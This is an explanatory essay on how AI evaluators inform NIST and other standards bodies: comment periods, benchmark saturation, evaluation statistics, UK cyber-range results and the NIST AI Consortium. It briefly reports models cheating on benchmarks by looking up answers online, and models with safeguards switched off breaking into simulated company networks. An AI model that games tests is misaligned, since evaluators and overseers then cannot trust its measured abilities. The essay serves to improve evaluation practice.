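# Feedback between standards bodies and AI evaluators beyond public comment periods

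## Who writes AI evaluation guidelines and how outsiders comment on them

An AI evaluation guideline is a voluntary document on how to design, run, analyse and report tests of AI systems. In the United States, their main author is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory within the Department of Commerce. Before finalising a guideline, NIST usually publishes a draft and opens a fixed comment period, often two or three months long, in which anyone may send written views.

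Evaluators keep learning after a public comment period closes. A new model may correctly answer nearly every question on a test that they relied on the year before, or find a way to cheat on it. Standards bodies could hear about such problems sooner through groups of outside members that meet year-round, or by running tests jointly with outsiders. Evaluators could also write and maintain the guidelines themselves. People in the field disagree about which of these approaches works best and how flawed comment periods are.

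### What an AI evaluation is

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. In an automated benchmark evaluation, software gives the model each task and marks its reply. Other evaluations depend on people. Red-teamers attack a system to find its weak points, and some researchers test how much better human subjects do a task with an AI system's help. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) treats that help as an "intervention" whose effect researchers have to measure, much as in a medical trial.

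In October 2026 Scale AI, which builds testing tools for governments and businesses, released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it developed with NIST's AI testing centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, where the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. Scale tested roughly 30 leading models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly. The best scored about 67%.

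A score of 67% on 600 questions means about 402 right answers, but the evaluator's choices affect that number. Prompt wording matters, since a model told to reason step by step may do better than one that has to answer at once. So does the treatment of refusals, especially in this field. If a model declines 60 questions and gets 402 of the other 540 right, it scores 67% when refusals count as wrong and 74% when they are excluded.

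Models also give different answers to the same question from one run to the next. A model with a 50% chance of getting a question right on each try has a 97% chance of getting it right at least once in five tries, so "best of five" and "average of five" scores can differ widely. A model with web access may be able to look up the answers. Scale kept its questions private for a related reason. Its policy head, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Free-text answers can be hard to score because a correct answer can take many forms, and the best automatic tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models.

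A test's 600 questions are only a sample of the possible questions. The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion, the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, gives about 1.9 percentage points for a score of 67%. The 95% confidence interval is therefore roughly 63% to 71%, and a rival model that scores 65% may be no worse. In its report AI 800-3, NIST studied this problem using results from 22 leading language models on three common benchmarks. Its researchers applied generalised linear mixed models, a statistical method that can account for differences in question difficulty, and found that in many cases this method measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

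### Evaluators and standards bodies

The evaluators are the people and organisations that design, run or study such tests. AI developers test their own models, and companies such as Scale test models made by others. University researchers and independent groups publish methods as well as results. One such group is METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, which are systems that use tools and carry out long tasks. Governments have also set up their own institutes. Ten countries and blocs, including the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The network completed its first guidance document in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That document (NAAIMES, 2026) covers automated evaluations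 but not red-teaming. For problems specific to testing agents, it refers readers to METR's protocol and a NIST draft, AI 800-2.

Standards bodies write technical standards or guidelines. Besides NIST, the most relevant here are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which work on AI together, and their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC. Standards bodies and AI evaluators overlap. NIST's AI centre tests models as well as writing guidelines about testing them, so its guideline writers get some of the feedback they need from colleagues.

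A guideline is voluntary, and its author alone decides what goes into it. NIST, for example, could read every comment it receives and accept none. A consensus standard is a document that a formal committee agrees on under fixed rules for balance, voting and appeal. It is usually voluntary too, but no single organisation controls the text.

A law, which is binding, may refer to documents of either sort. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, a company that follows a harmonised European standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, once the European Commission has listed that standard in the EU's Official Journal. The United States relies more on industry, and NIST describes the country as having a "private sector-led approach" to standards. A guideline can still gain some force there when a buyer, such as a government agency, writes it into a contract.

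### How a formal committee works

ISO and IEC write AI standards in a joint subcommittee, SC 42, whose members are national standards bodies, one for each country. An evaluator who wants to influence a standard normally joins a national committee first, and that committee may nominate them to a working group, where experts draft the text. The national bodies comment on the draft, often more than once, and the working group must address their comments. The national bodies then have twelve weeks to vote on a near-final version. It passes if at least two thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all the votes are against. Consensus means that no important party maintains a substantial objection, so it does not require unanimity. A national body that thinks the committee has broken the rules can appeal. CEN and CENELEC work in a similar way through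 a joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, but their voting rules take account of each country's size, and their members must adopt a finished European standard as a national one. The process commonly takes about three years from proposal to publication.

The standards published so far include little about how to run a benchmark. In a 2026 keynote for the American National Standards Institute's innovation summit, Schlenoff listed the main ISO/IEC standards on AI since 2023, which cover risk management, company management systems, impact assessments and the bodies that audit companies. He noted that no consensus standards existed yet for AI agents. NIST lists methods for "testing, evaluation, verification and validation" (TEVV) among the areas where standards are urgently needed. Until committees write those standards, evaluators who want official advice on testing have to rely mostly on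 guidelines.

### The centre behind NIST's guidelines

The part of NIST that writes guidelines on AI evaluation began as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. By 12 October 2026, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This change followed a 29 September order in which President Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch, according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*.

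The centre's formal duties barely changed when it was renamed for the second time. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* and NIST's later *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* both begin their lists of duties with developing guidelines and helping industry develop voluntary standards. Both then list voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and tests of capabilities that may threaten national security.

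ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, put the US centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The director it hired in April 2026 left within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also its acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the centre had also stopped publishing its research. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had advanced a bill that would give the centre a basis in law.

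### One guideline from draft to present: NIST AI 800-2

On 30 January 2026 the centre, then still CAISI, released AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, as an "initial public draft". According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems, whether as developers, deployers or third-party testers. CAISI based the practices on its own work testing advanced models with American AI companies and on measurement research at NIST and elsewhere. It arranged them in three groups and added a glossary.

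The first group of practices covers objectives and the choice of benchmark. According to Smith's (2026) summary in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, CAISI asks evaluators to record what they want to measure, how they will use the result, and whether a benchmark measures their target directly or is only a proxy. DualChem shows why this is useful, since a model's accuracy on chemistry questions is at best a proxy for how much it would help a novice make something dangerous.

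The next set of practices covers implementing and running a test. CAISI wants results that are comparable across models and relevant to real-world use. It also wants evaluators to control costs, because a model that does more reasoning can score higher, and to guard against cheating, such as a model searching for the answers online. These aims can conflict. Allowing web access makes a test more realistic, since many people use AI systems that have it, but the test may then measure how well the model finds leaked answers. Smith reports that CAISI singled out the decision about internet access as particularly consequential.

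The remaining practices concern analysis and reporting. Evaluators should give confidence intervals or standard errors with their scores, and should not claim more than the test supports. CAISI also said that automated benchmarks suit tasks that are structured, checkable and stable over time, and work less well for tasks that are subjective, change over time or involve a person throughout.

The comment period lasted 60 days and closed on 31 March. NIST accepted emailed comments on any part of the draft and in any form, from a marked-up copy to a list of bullet points. It specifically asked what was missing, what was wrong or unclear, which practices were established or still emerging, and when another kind of evaluation would work better. It sought comments from people who read evaluation reports, such as procurement specialists, as well as those who write them. Civil rights and civil society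 groups were among those who replied, and their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) is dated 31 March. CAISI did not plan to publish the comments, though it warned that they might become public anyway, and the announcement includes no promise to answer them.

In the announcement, CAISI called the practices "preliminary" and said it expected to write further guidelines for other types of evaluation. It did not say when it would publish a final version of AI 800-2 or how often it would revise it afterwards. AI 800-2 is labeled an "initial public draft", so another draft could follow, as happened with one of the old AI Safety Institute's earlier guidelines.

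NIST does not seem to have published a final version of AI 800-2. The guidance that NAAIMES completed in July still linked to it as an initial public draft. In early December 2026, NIST's list of the centre's updates included AI 800-3 and AI 800-4 (a report on current practices and challenges) but no final AI 800-2, though the list may be incomplete. Eight months after comments closed, evaluators who want to follow AI 800-2 therefore still appear to be working from the January draft.

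NIST has meanwhile opened new comment periods. In August, NIST (2026) announced AI 200-2, a framework for assessing what AI systems do in real-world use. On 24 November, with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), CAISSI asked for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the help that a model gives people beyond what they could already do. This time the comment period lasts 90 days, until 22 February 2027. NIST has other channels, including a membership consortium and the preliminary standards it calls zero drafts, but members of the public with views on how to measure uplift will again submit them in writing before a deadline.

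## Public comment periods: the case for them and the case that they fall short

Anyone can take part in a NIST comment period without joining a committee, paying a fee, signing a research agreement or showing that they know anything about AI. For AI 800-2, a graduate student reporting one mistake had the same draft, deadline and email address as a company with a hundred testers.

### What an open call can bring in

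One reply to AI 800-2 came from eighteen civil rights and civil society organisations, whose members would rarely sit on a technical committee about benchmarks. The signatories included Common Cause, UnidosUS and the Bazelon Center for Mental Health Law. The National Fair Housing Alliance, which campaigns against housing discrimination, led the effort, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that also signed.

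The Alliance tried out the draft before commenting on it. *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes how it tested several language models that recommended homes to potential buyers, to see whether they created or amplified racial bias and "steering", which means pointing buyers towards or away from areas because of their race. The Alliance concluded that the highest-stakes decisions came at the start, when evaluators decide what to measure and why. An evaluator could follow the rest of the draft perfectly and still miss discrimination if they never set out to look for it.

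The coalition therefore asked CAISI to amend Practice 1.1, on evaluation objectives, so that tests in high-stakes fields would cover two kinds of discrimination. The coalition defined disparate treatment as a model giving different outputs for identical inputs across groups that civil rights law protects. An evaluator can look for it by giving a model two homebuyer profiles that differ only in race and comparing the homes it recommends. Disparate impact is harder to detect because a model that receives no information about race may still send one group to areas with worse schools by sorting buyers on their credit history. The coalition also wanted evaluators to record whether their chosen benchmark could detect such disparities.

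Its other main request was for benchmarks in specific fields, such as housing, lending, criminal justice, child welfare, education and employment. Researchers have built many tests of general ability, but a model's score in chemistry or coding is weak evidence of how the model treats homebuyers.

Parts of the letter would be useful to any evaluator. The Alliance's automated scoring missed hallucinations and faulty prompt templates, which its staff found only by reading the raw output. The letter also warned of "endpoint volatility", meaning that a test that uses one company's language model to grade another model's answers stops working once that company withdraws the grading model.

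The letter is weaker evidence of how common these problems are, because it contains no figures from the housing trial. Several of its requests also fit poorly in a voluntary guideline. The coalition wanted CAISI to "require" some steps and make others mandatory, and paying for new benchmarks is a matter for NIST's budget. Even so, a group of only AI testers might never have raised housing discrimination, and CAISI got a free practical trial of its draft.

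Comments can also go on the public record, so that outsiders can see who asked for what, but NIST's practice varies. When it consulted on security requirements for sensitive government information, NIST (2025) promised to post every comment with contact details removed. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), the call for comments on AI 200-2, said only that NIST "may release comments" and that freedom of information law applied to them. CAISI did not plan to publish the comments on AI 800-2. The coalition's letter is public because coalition members chose to publicise it. If a developer had privately asked CAISI to weaken a practice, other commenters would have had no chance to respond.

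Equal access also has a limit. Everybody gets the draft on the same day, but some outsiders have already influenced it. Before CAISI wrote AI 800-2, the AI companies it worked with had shown it how they test models, while the fair housing groups had to wait for the draft.

The time that commenters get also differs from one draft to the next. These are four of NIST's recent windows:

| Draft | Subject | Comment period | Days |
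|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | 30 January to 31 March 2026 | 60 |
| AI 200-2 | Testing AI systems in real-world use | 7 August to 6 October 2026 | 60 |
| SP 2400-102 | Attacks on machine learning systems | 9 November to 18 December 2026 | 39 |
| SP 2400-801 | Measuring uplift | 24 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 | 90 |

NIST's comment period for the uplift draft is 50% longer than the one for AI 200-2. Some of the extra month falls over Christmas and New Year, but it could still help a coalition that needs to run a trial and then get 18 organisations to agree on a text. Commenters on the draft on machine learning attacks, which NIST (2026) announced two weeks before the uplift draft, have less than half as long to respond.

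### Objections to comment periods

A standards body settles most of a draft's structure before the public sees it. CAISI, for example, had already limited AI 800-2 to automated benchmarks. It could easily add a sentence about disparate impact to Practice 1.1. But it would have to write a different document to provide the tiered framework the coalition also wanted, with stricter standards for high-stakes fields, human review, red-teaming and monitoring after a system's release.

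NIST can deal with this objection by asking earlier, and it has sometimes done so. In November 2022, it published an annotated outline for a new edition of its guide to measuring information security and took comments until the following February (NIST, 2022). In January 2024, it published the full draft, Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri's *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (2024), as the first volume of a guide it had since divided into volumes. Authors can easily make such a change while they have only an outline. In its *PRE-DRAFT Call for Comments* (2020), NIST also asked for views on its supply chain guidelines before it had a full new draft, though it allowed just 24 days for replies.

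A single comment period also gives people only one chance to respond, so they cannot check whether the drafters understood them or point out that a correction has introduced a new mistake. NIST usually addresses this with a second draft. It promised one when it released the 2022 outline, and one may yet follow for AI 800-2. But extra rounds are slow. NIST kept the outline of the security guide open for comment for 105 days and the full draft for 61, with more than ten months in between. The two rounds took 16 months from the start of the first to the end of the second, and the drafters still had new comments to work through after that.

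Letters are a poor way to settle a technical disagreement, too. Suppose an evaluator tells CAISI that a benchmark with fixed questions cannot measure disparate impact, which depends on who uses a system and what happens to them afterwards. The coalition might agree and propose a field trial instead, or narrow its request to disparate treatment. The two sides could resolve this in a short conversation. In a comment period, neither may know the other has written, and CAISI has to guess what each would accept.

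NIST also holds workshops, where participants can answer one another. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), more than 400 people from government, industry, academia and elsewhere attended one in May 2026 on how to handle attacks on AI systems and harm from their misuse or malfunction. When NIST published its report on the workshop in November, nearly six months later, the discussion had yet to change a guideline, and the report listed an update to the incident response guidelines as future work. NIST also talks to experts privately, as it did before drafting its report on machine learning attacks. Private talks allow an exchange of views, but only with the people NIST chooses to contact, so they lack the equal access that makes comment periods attractive.

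Another complaint is that commenting takes a lot of work. The coalition's letter drew on a trial with several models, manual checks of their output and a good knowledge of civil rights law. Large AI developers can pay policy staff to write such letters, but a university researcher who builds benchmarks has to find time between other duties. Comment periods can also overlap. An evaluator interested in both uplift and security had two NIST drafts to read between 24 November and 18 December 2026.

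This objection applies more strongly to most of the alternatives. A comment on AI 800-2 could be a short email, while an expert who joins an ISO working group may spend three years on one standard. Small organisations can also share the work, as the fair housing coalition did when one member ran the trial and 17 others added their names. NIST warned that its staff may use AI to summarise comments on AI 200-2. That should help a small team handle hundreds of short comments, although a summary could easily leave out the one unusual point that justified asking the public.

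Findings made after the deadline are a harder problem. A week after comments on AI 800-2 closed, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking abilities were well beyond those of earlier models. Evaluators who learned something from testing it had no obvious way to get that into the guideline. They could email NIST without knowing whether anyone would read a late comment, or wait for a second draft that had no date. They could also respond to a different draft, but AI 200-2 did not open for comment until August, and after it closed in October, seven weeks passed before NIST opened its draft on uplift.

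CAISI's own staff probably see many of the same problems when they test new models, and NIST is free to use a late finding at any time, but outsiders cannot count on either. More drafts and workshops would help only up to a point, because each has its own closing date.

### How old the evidence becomes

A simple calculation shows how much these delays matter. Let *L* be the time from the close of evidence, the last day on which a new finding can affect the text, to publication. Let *R* be the revision interval, the time between one edition and the next. Someone who consults the guideline *t* months after publication relies on evidence that is at least *L* + *t* months old. Over the life of an edition, *t* runs from 0 to *R*. If people consult the guideline at a steady rate, *t* averages *R*/2, so the average age of the newest evidence behind it is

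*L* + *R*/2.

In an illustrative guideline with *L* = 9 months and *R* = 24 months, the newest evidence is 9 months old on the day of publication and 33 months old just before the next edition. Its average age is 9 + 12 = 21 months. With *L* = 2 and *R* = 6, the average falls to 2 + 3 = 5 months and the maximum to 8.

A nine-month lag is plausible, although these numbers are not estimates of NIST's schedule. AI 800-2 would have that lag if NIST used no findings from after 31 March and published the final version at the end of December. The formula counts only the newest evidence, which makes a guideline look more current than it is, since most of the rest will be older. But if most people read a guideline when it first comes out, the average will be closer to *L*.

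The comment period itself accounts for little of the 21 months. If the evidence closes on the day that comments do, the window comes before *L* and adds nothing to it. At worst, NIST stops accepting new findings when it releases the draft and uses the window only to correct errors. A 60-day window then makes up about two of the nine months in *L*. This table, which is also illustrative, compares the effect of removing it with the effect of other changes:

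| Change to the schedule | *L* (months) | *R* (months) | Average age (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 24 | 21 |
| Abolish the comment period | 7 | 24 | 19 |
| Finish the text six months sooner | 3 | 24 | 15 |
| Publish a new edition every year | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Fast schedule | 2 | 6 | 5 |

Abolishing the comment period would reduce the age of NIST's evidence by about a tenth, but NIST would lose letters like the coalition's. Finishing the text six months sooner or revising it every year would reduce the age by three times as much, though frequent revision burdens the people who have to follow the guideline.

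A two-month comment window is much harder to fit into the fast schedule. If NIST published every six months, with two months for comments and two more to address them, it would have only two months left to write each draft. A standards body that wanted evidence this recent would probably need shorter windows, smaller revisions or a way to take comments all year.

Some of NIST's revision intervals are far longer than 24 months. In October 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft revision of an information security handbook that dates from 2006. With a revision interval of at least 20 years, *R*/2 alone is at least ten years. That may be tolerable for a handbook for executives, which covers lasting topics such as governance and staff training and leaves technical detail to other documents. Advice on testing AI agents would become outdated much sooner.

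### How quickly AI tests go out of date

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so well that it no longer distinguishes between them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that benchmarks their designers expected to last for years are now saturated within months. The best models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark built to be hard for AI.

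Models from different companies have also become harder to tell apart. In March 2026 the top four companies were within 22 points of each other on the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the first company's model to the fourth's only about 53% of the time.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic study of benchmark saturation so far. It covers 60 text-based benchmarks, many of which leading AI developers use in their own reports. Its saturation index is exp(−*d*²), where *d* is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is close to 1 when random error could easily explain the gap, and close to 0 when the best model is clearly ahead. It was at least 0.7, the study's threshold for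 high saturation, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 on 14 of them.

Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant. The first figure matters more to someone writing a guideline. If they recommended a set of recent benchmarks and planned to revise the list every two years, they could expect a good part of it to stop being useful before the next edition.

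The figure of nearly half depends heavily on one statistical choice. For example, on a 600-question test where the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88%, the usual formula gives the gap a standard error of 1.8 percentage points and an index of 0.29, which counts as low. Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions with its square root to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating their results, so their formula treats 600 questions as about 24. This raises the standard error to 8.9 points and the index to 0.95, which counts as very high. When they used the full number of questions, the order of the benchmarks changed little (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands. Their ranking of benchmarks is therefore more reliable than their count of saturated ones.

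They also looked for features that keep a benchmark useful. Larger tests did better, but partly because the formula includes the standard error, which shrinks as questions are added. Tests written by experts seemed to last longer than others of a similar age. Some developers keep their questions private, as Scale did with its chemistry benchmark, but this made no clear difference. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to settle the matter.

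Saturation is not always a fault, either. If a test is sound and every leading model gets nearly everything right, the models may have mastered the task. The index can also be high when all the models are stuck at the same low score, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. They recommend that benchmark developers decide in advance when they will revise or retire a benchmark. In slides for the same study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) pointed out that governments need stable measuring tools for regulation but rely on benchmarks that lose their ability to distinguish models.

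### The UK's cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute has repeatedly had to replace its hardest tests in 2026. It uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next-best model. It failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. The institute warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish the most capable models.

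That took about a month. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, as Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* called the institute's test environment saturated.

The institute then built harder ranges. It spent five months on the hardest, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and had the country's National Cyber Security Centre review the design. This network had stronger security, and the designers planted no way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs when the institute tested a pre-release version between 10 and 13 November. The slightly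 older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished. The institute's head, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he and his colleagues had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, also reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The success rate on Zero Energy therefore went from zero to 100% in one generation of models, so it can't be used to rank the two Astra models, but time and cost can. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Evaluators can make a saturated test more useful by reporting time and cost as well as success.

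The results show how fast a carefully built test can stop being difficult. They do not measure what members of the public could do with either model, because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended.

All of this happened after comments on AI 800-2 had closed. If NIST had finished a guideline that spring and recommended The Last Ones as a challenge for the best models, its advice would have been out of date within weeks. Much of what CAISI put into AI 800-2 will last longer. Evaluators should state what they want to measure and report how uncertain their results are, however capable the models become. Advice on choosing a hard enough test, preventing new forms of cheating or knowing when to retire a benchmark goes out of date much sooner. The average of 21 months is therefore a serious problem for some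 parts of a guideline and a minor one for others, but a standards body that revises the whole document at once has to update every part on the same schedule.

### What benchmark developers hear from users

A comment period carries information from evaluators to the standards body. Evaluators also need to know how other people use their tests, and some hear very little. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, reports interviews with five people who had developed AI safety benchmarks covering subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language. Four worked in industry at the time and one in academia. The researchers spoke to each for about an hour between November 2025 and January 2026, then coded the transcripts for common themes.

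The developers hoped that people would use their benchmarks to measure progress, compare models or hold companies to account, but were often unsure whether anybody did. One had posted his benchmark on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models and data, and presented it at a conference, but did not know if other developers had adopted it. He had planned to keep improving it, but had little reason to without any sign that people were using it.

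Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He assumed that AI companies would soon train their models on any question he published, so he gave each dataset an estimated expiry date. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and did not plan to. They mentioned the time and money involved, and one said he struggled to get the new data he would need.

Those who worked in industry did not rely on published benchmarks to evaluate their own products. They preferred red-teaming, usage records and user feedback, and they changed these internal tests constantly. Companies may therefore hold much of the best evidence about which tests work, and neither public benchmark developers nor guideline writers see it unless a company shares it.

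Five interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. Li and colleagues found their participants through professional contacts and social media, and they acknowledge that people may describe their own work too favourably. That bias would lead developers to exaggerate how well they maintain their benchmarks, so it is unlikely to explain why four of the five said they had made no updates. The interviews were about safety benchmarks, where experts often disagree about the right answer. Developers of coding or mathematics tests may hear more from their users.

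Li and colleagues suggest that NIST could collect information about how people use benchmarks and pass it on to the benchmarks' developers, since it already works with both universities and companies. The comment period for AI 800-2 was poorly suited to this because it was brief and CAISI planned not to share the replies. If a company had explained in a comment why it abandoned a public benchmark, the benchmark's developer might never have found out.

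## The case for standing groups run by the standards body

A standards body could also work with evaluators all year, starting before it has a draft. An evaluator in a standing group could report a finding in the month they made it. They could argue about what a guideline should cover while it was still an outline, and reply to members who disagreed.

Evaluators can report a finding much sooner to a standing group than through a public comment period. If a standards body revises a guideline every 24 months and takes comments for two of them, an evaluator who makes a finding at a random time has a one in twelve chance of being able to submit it right away. Otherwise the wait averages 11 months, so the overall average is about ten months. A group that met monthly would hear of the finding in about two weeks on average.

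A standing group's findings benefit readers only if the authors can still change the text. In the illustrative guideline with *L* = 9 months and *R* = 24 months, the newest evidence is 21 months old on average. If a standing group could add findings until two months before publication, *L* would fall to 2 months and the average age to 14, without any extra editions. But the authors would then be changing the text after the public had commented on it, and only members of the group could object.

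Companies may also tell a standing group things they would leave out of a public letter. The industry developers Li and colleagues interviewed relied on internal tests, and a contract can set terms for sharing the results. In March 2026, NIST (2026) told its outside advisory committee that CAISI had signed agreements with METR, Scale AI, the research group RAND and others. The agreements gave CAISI access to private benchmarks and allowed it to share benchmarks it had improved.

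Some evaluators welcomed a standing group from the start. When NIST launched its consortium in 2024, it published a statement from METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, who said she was "very excited" to support its work on evaluation science. In May 2026, NIST's own researchers called industry engagement and practical evaluations key to faster adoption of AI standards, according to GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026).

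### Joining the NIST AI Consortium

NIST's main standing group for AI is the NIST AI Consortium, a membership body for research on how to measure AI systems. An organisation applies with a letter of interest, which must describe the role it would play, its expertise, and the products, data or other technical resources it would use.

NIST estimates that the form takes about five minutes. The agency is looking for expertise in testing methods, security flaws, economics and psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities and traits. Members may contribute models, data, computing infrastructure or space for workshops. NIST does not treat the letter as confidential, so a company with secret test results has to leave them out at this stage.

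NIST then screens the applicants. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, organisations can apply at any time, but NIST reviews the letters in batches. According to its application page, NIST expects to do this about twice a year and selects from the complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. An organisation that just misses a review could wait about six months for the next one, far longer than it would take to email a comment on a draft.

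A successful applicant signs a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), the contract that NIST and other US federal laboratories use for joint research with outsiders. NIST may offer a different agreement to an organisation that cannot legally sign a CRADA. The member names a project team and a principal investigator, who is NIST's main contact for research.

The contract must name everyone who contributes, including temporary helpers and people who assist with the research but never deal with NIST or other members. To add a colleague, a member needs a contract amendment, and the colleague cannot take part until NIST returns the completed amendment. In July 2026, NIST was still amending existing members' contracts to reflect the consortium's new scope, and it planned to handle most changes to project teams after that.

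These rules affect how quickly a new finding can reach the consortium. An engineer at a member company who discovers that a model can cheat on a popular benchmark can raise it at once if she is on the project team. Otherwise a colleague may be able to report it, but the engineer cannot join the discussion until NIST amends the contract. The person who knows most about a new problem may well be someone the company had no reason to name a year earlier.

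### The six task groups

Members work together in task groups. NIST announced six of them in May 2026, when it renamed the consortium and widened its scope:

| Task group | Planned work |
|---|---|
| AI TEVV Zero Draft | Help people determine whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use, through a preliminary standard on testing |
| Annotation for AI Risks & Validity | Support a tool kit for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a NIST evaluation programme |
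| AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods | Identify and prioritise gaps, barriers and open questions in evaluation science |
| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | Work with IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, on misinformation, data leaks, faulty reasoning and attacks on language models |
| AI Documentation Cards | Write templates for documenting datasets, models, systems and tests |
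| Chemical and Biological Security | Share new ways to measure and evaluate AI systems in these fields |

The Evaluation and Measurement Methods group is the most relevant to feedback on guidelines. It can regularly ask what is missing from the whole field, whereas NIST asked commenters on AI 800-2 what was missing from one draft. The group is supposed to collect views from different sectors, types of organisation and roles, and decide which problems matter most. NIST has not given it the job of writing a guideline.

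In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, CAISI had already listed the kind of questions the group might consider. The first was about validity, or whether a test measures what its users think it does. Others were how evaluators can tell whether a model saw the test questions during training, how well tests before release predict what happens afterwards, and when one AI system can reliably grade another.

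Other questions on the list concern how to interpret a score. Some reports leave out error bars, and many have no human baseline. An AI diagnostic tool's accuracy means much more when readers can compare it with that of expert physicians. Keller and her colleagues also wanted better ways to combine or compare results from different tests. Their last group of questions was about measuring AI systems in real use, including how to involve users, subject experts and the public in assessments.

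Evaluators outside NIST have evidence on several of these points. The fair housing coalition found that automated scoring missed hallucinations, which bears on the use of AI systems as graders. The UK AI Security Institute found that two models that both pass a test can still differ in time and cost. The coalition had to put its finding in a letter about AI 800-2, and the institute made its finding months after comments closed. A standing group could consider both findings and ask other members whether they had seen similar results.

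CAISI called its list of questions an initial selection, did not rank them, and invited comments by email. The group would therefore contribute mainly by setting priorities, which would help a small testing centre that cannot study everything at once. A hospital, a bank and an AI developer would probably choose different priorities, but in a group they could at least hear one another's reasons.

NIST does not seem to have explained how these priorities will reach the people who write its guidelines. The group might decide that evaluators urgently need advice on when to retire a saturated benchmark, and NIST could still publish its next guideline without that advice.

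### What the consortium has produced

The consortium began in February 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 200 members. NIST called it the largest collection of test and evaluation teams yet assembled. More than 600 organisations had sent letters of interest, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). NIST's *AISIC Member List* (2024) includes Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, as well as Anthropic, Amazon, Bank of America, BP and Beck's Superior Hybrids, a seed company.

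NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)* describes a plan for members to help develop guidelines, benchmarks for potentially harmful capabilities, testing environments and red-teaming methods. Members would also have a shared space for knowledge and data. They worked in five groups, covering risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. White, Malaika and colleagues reported that members of one open-source foundation's AI community joined all five.

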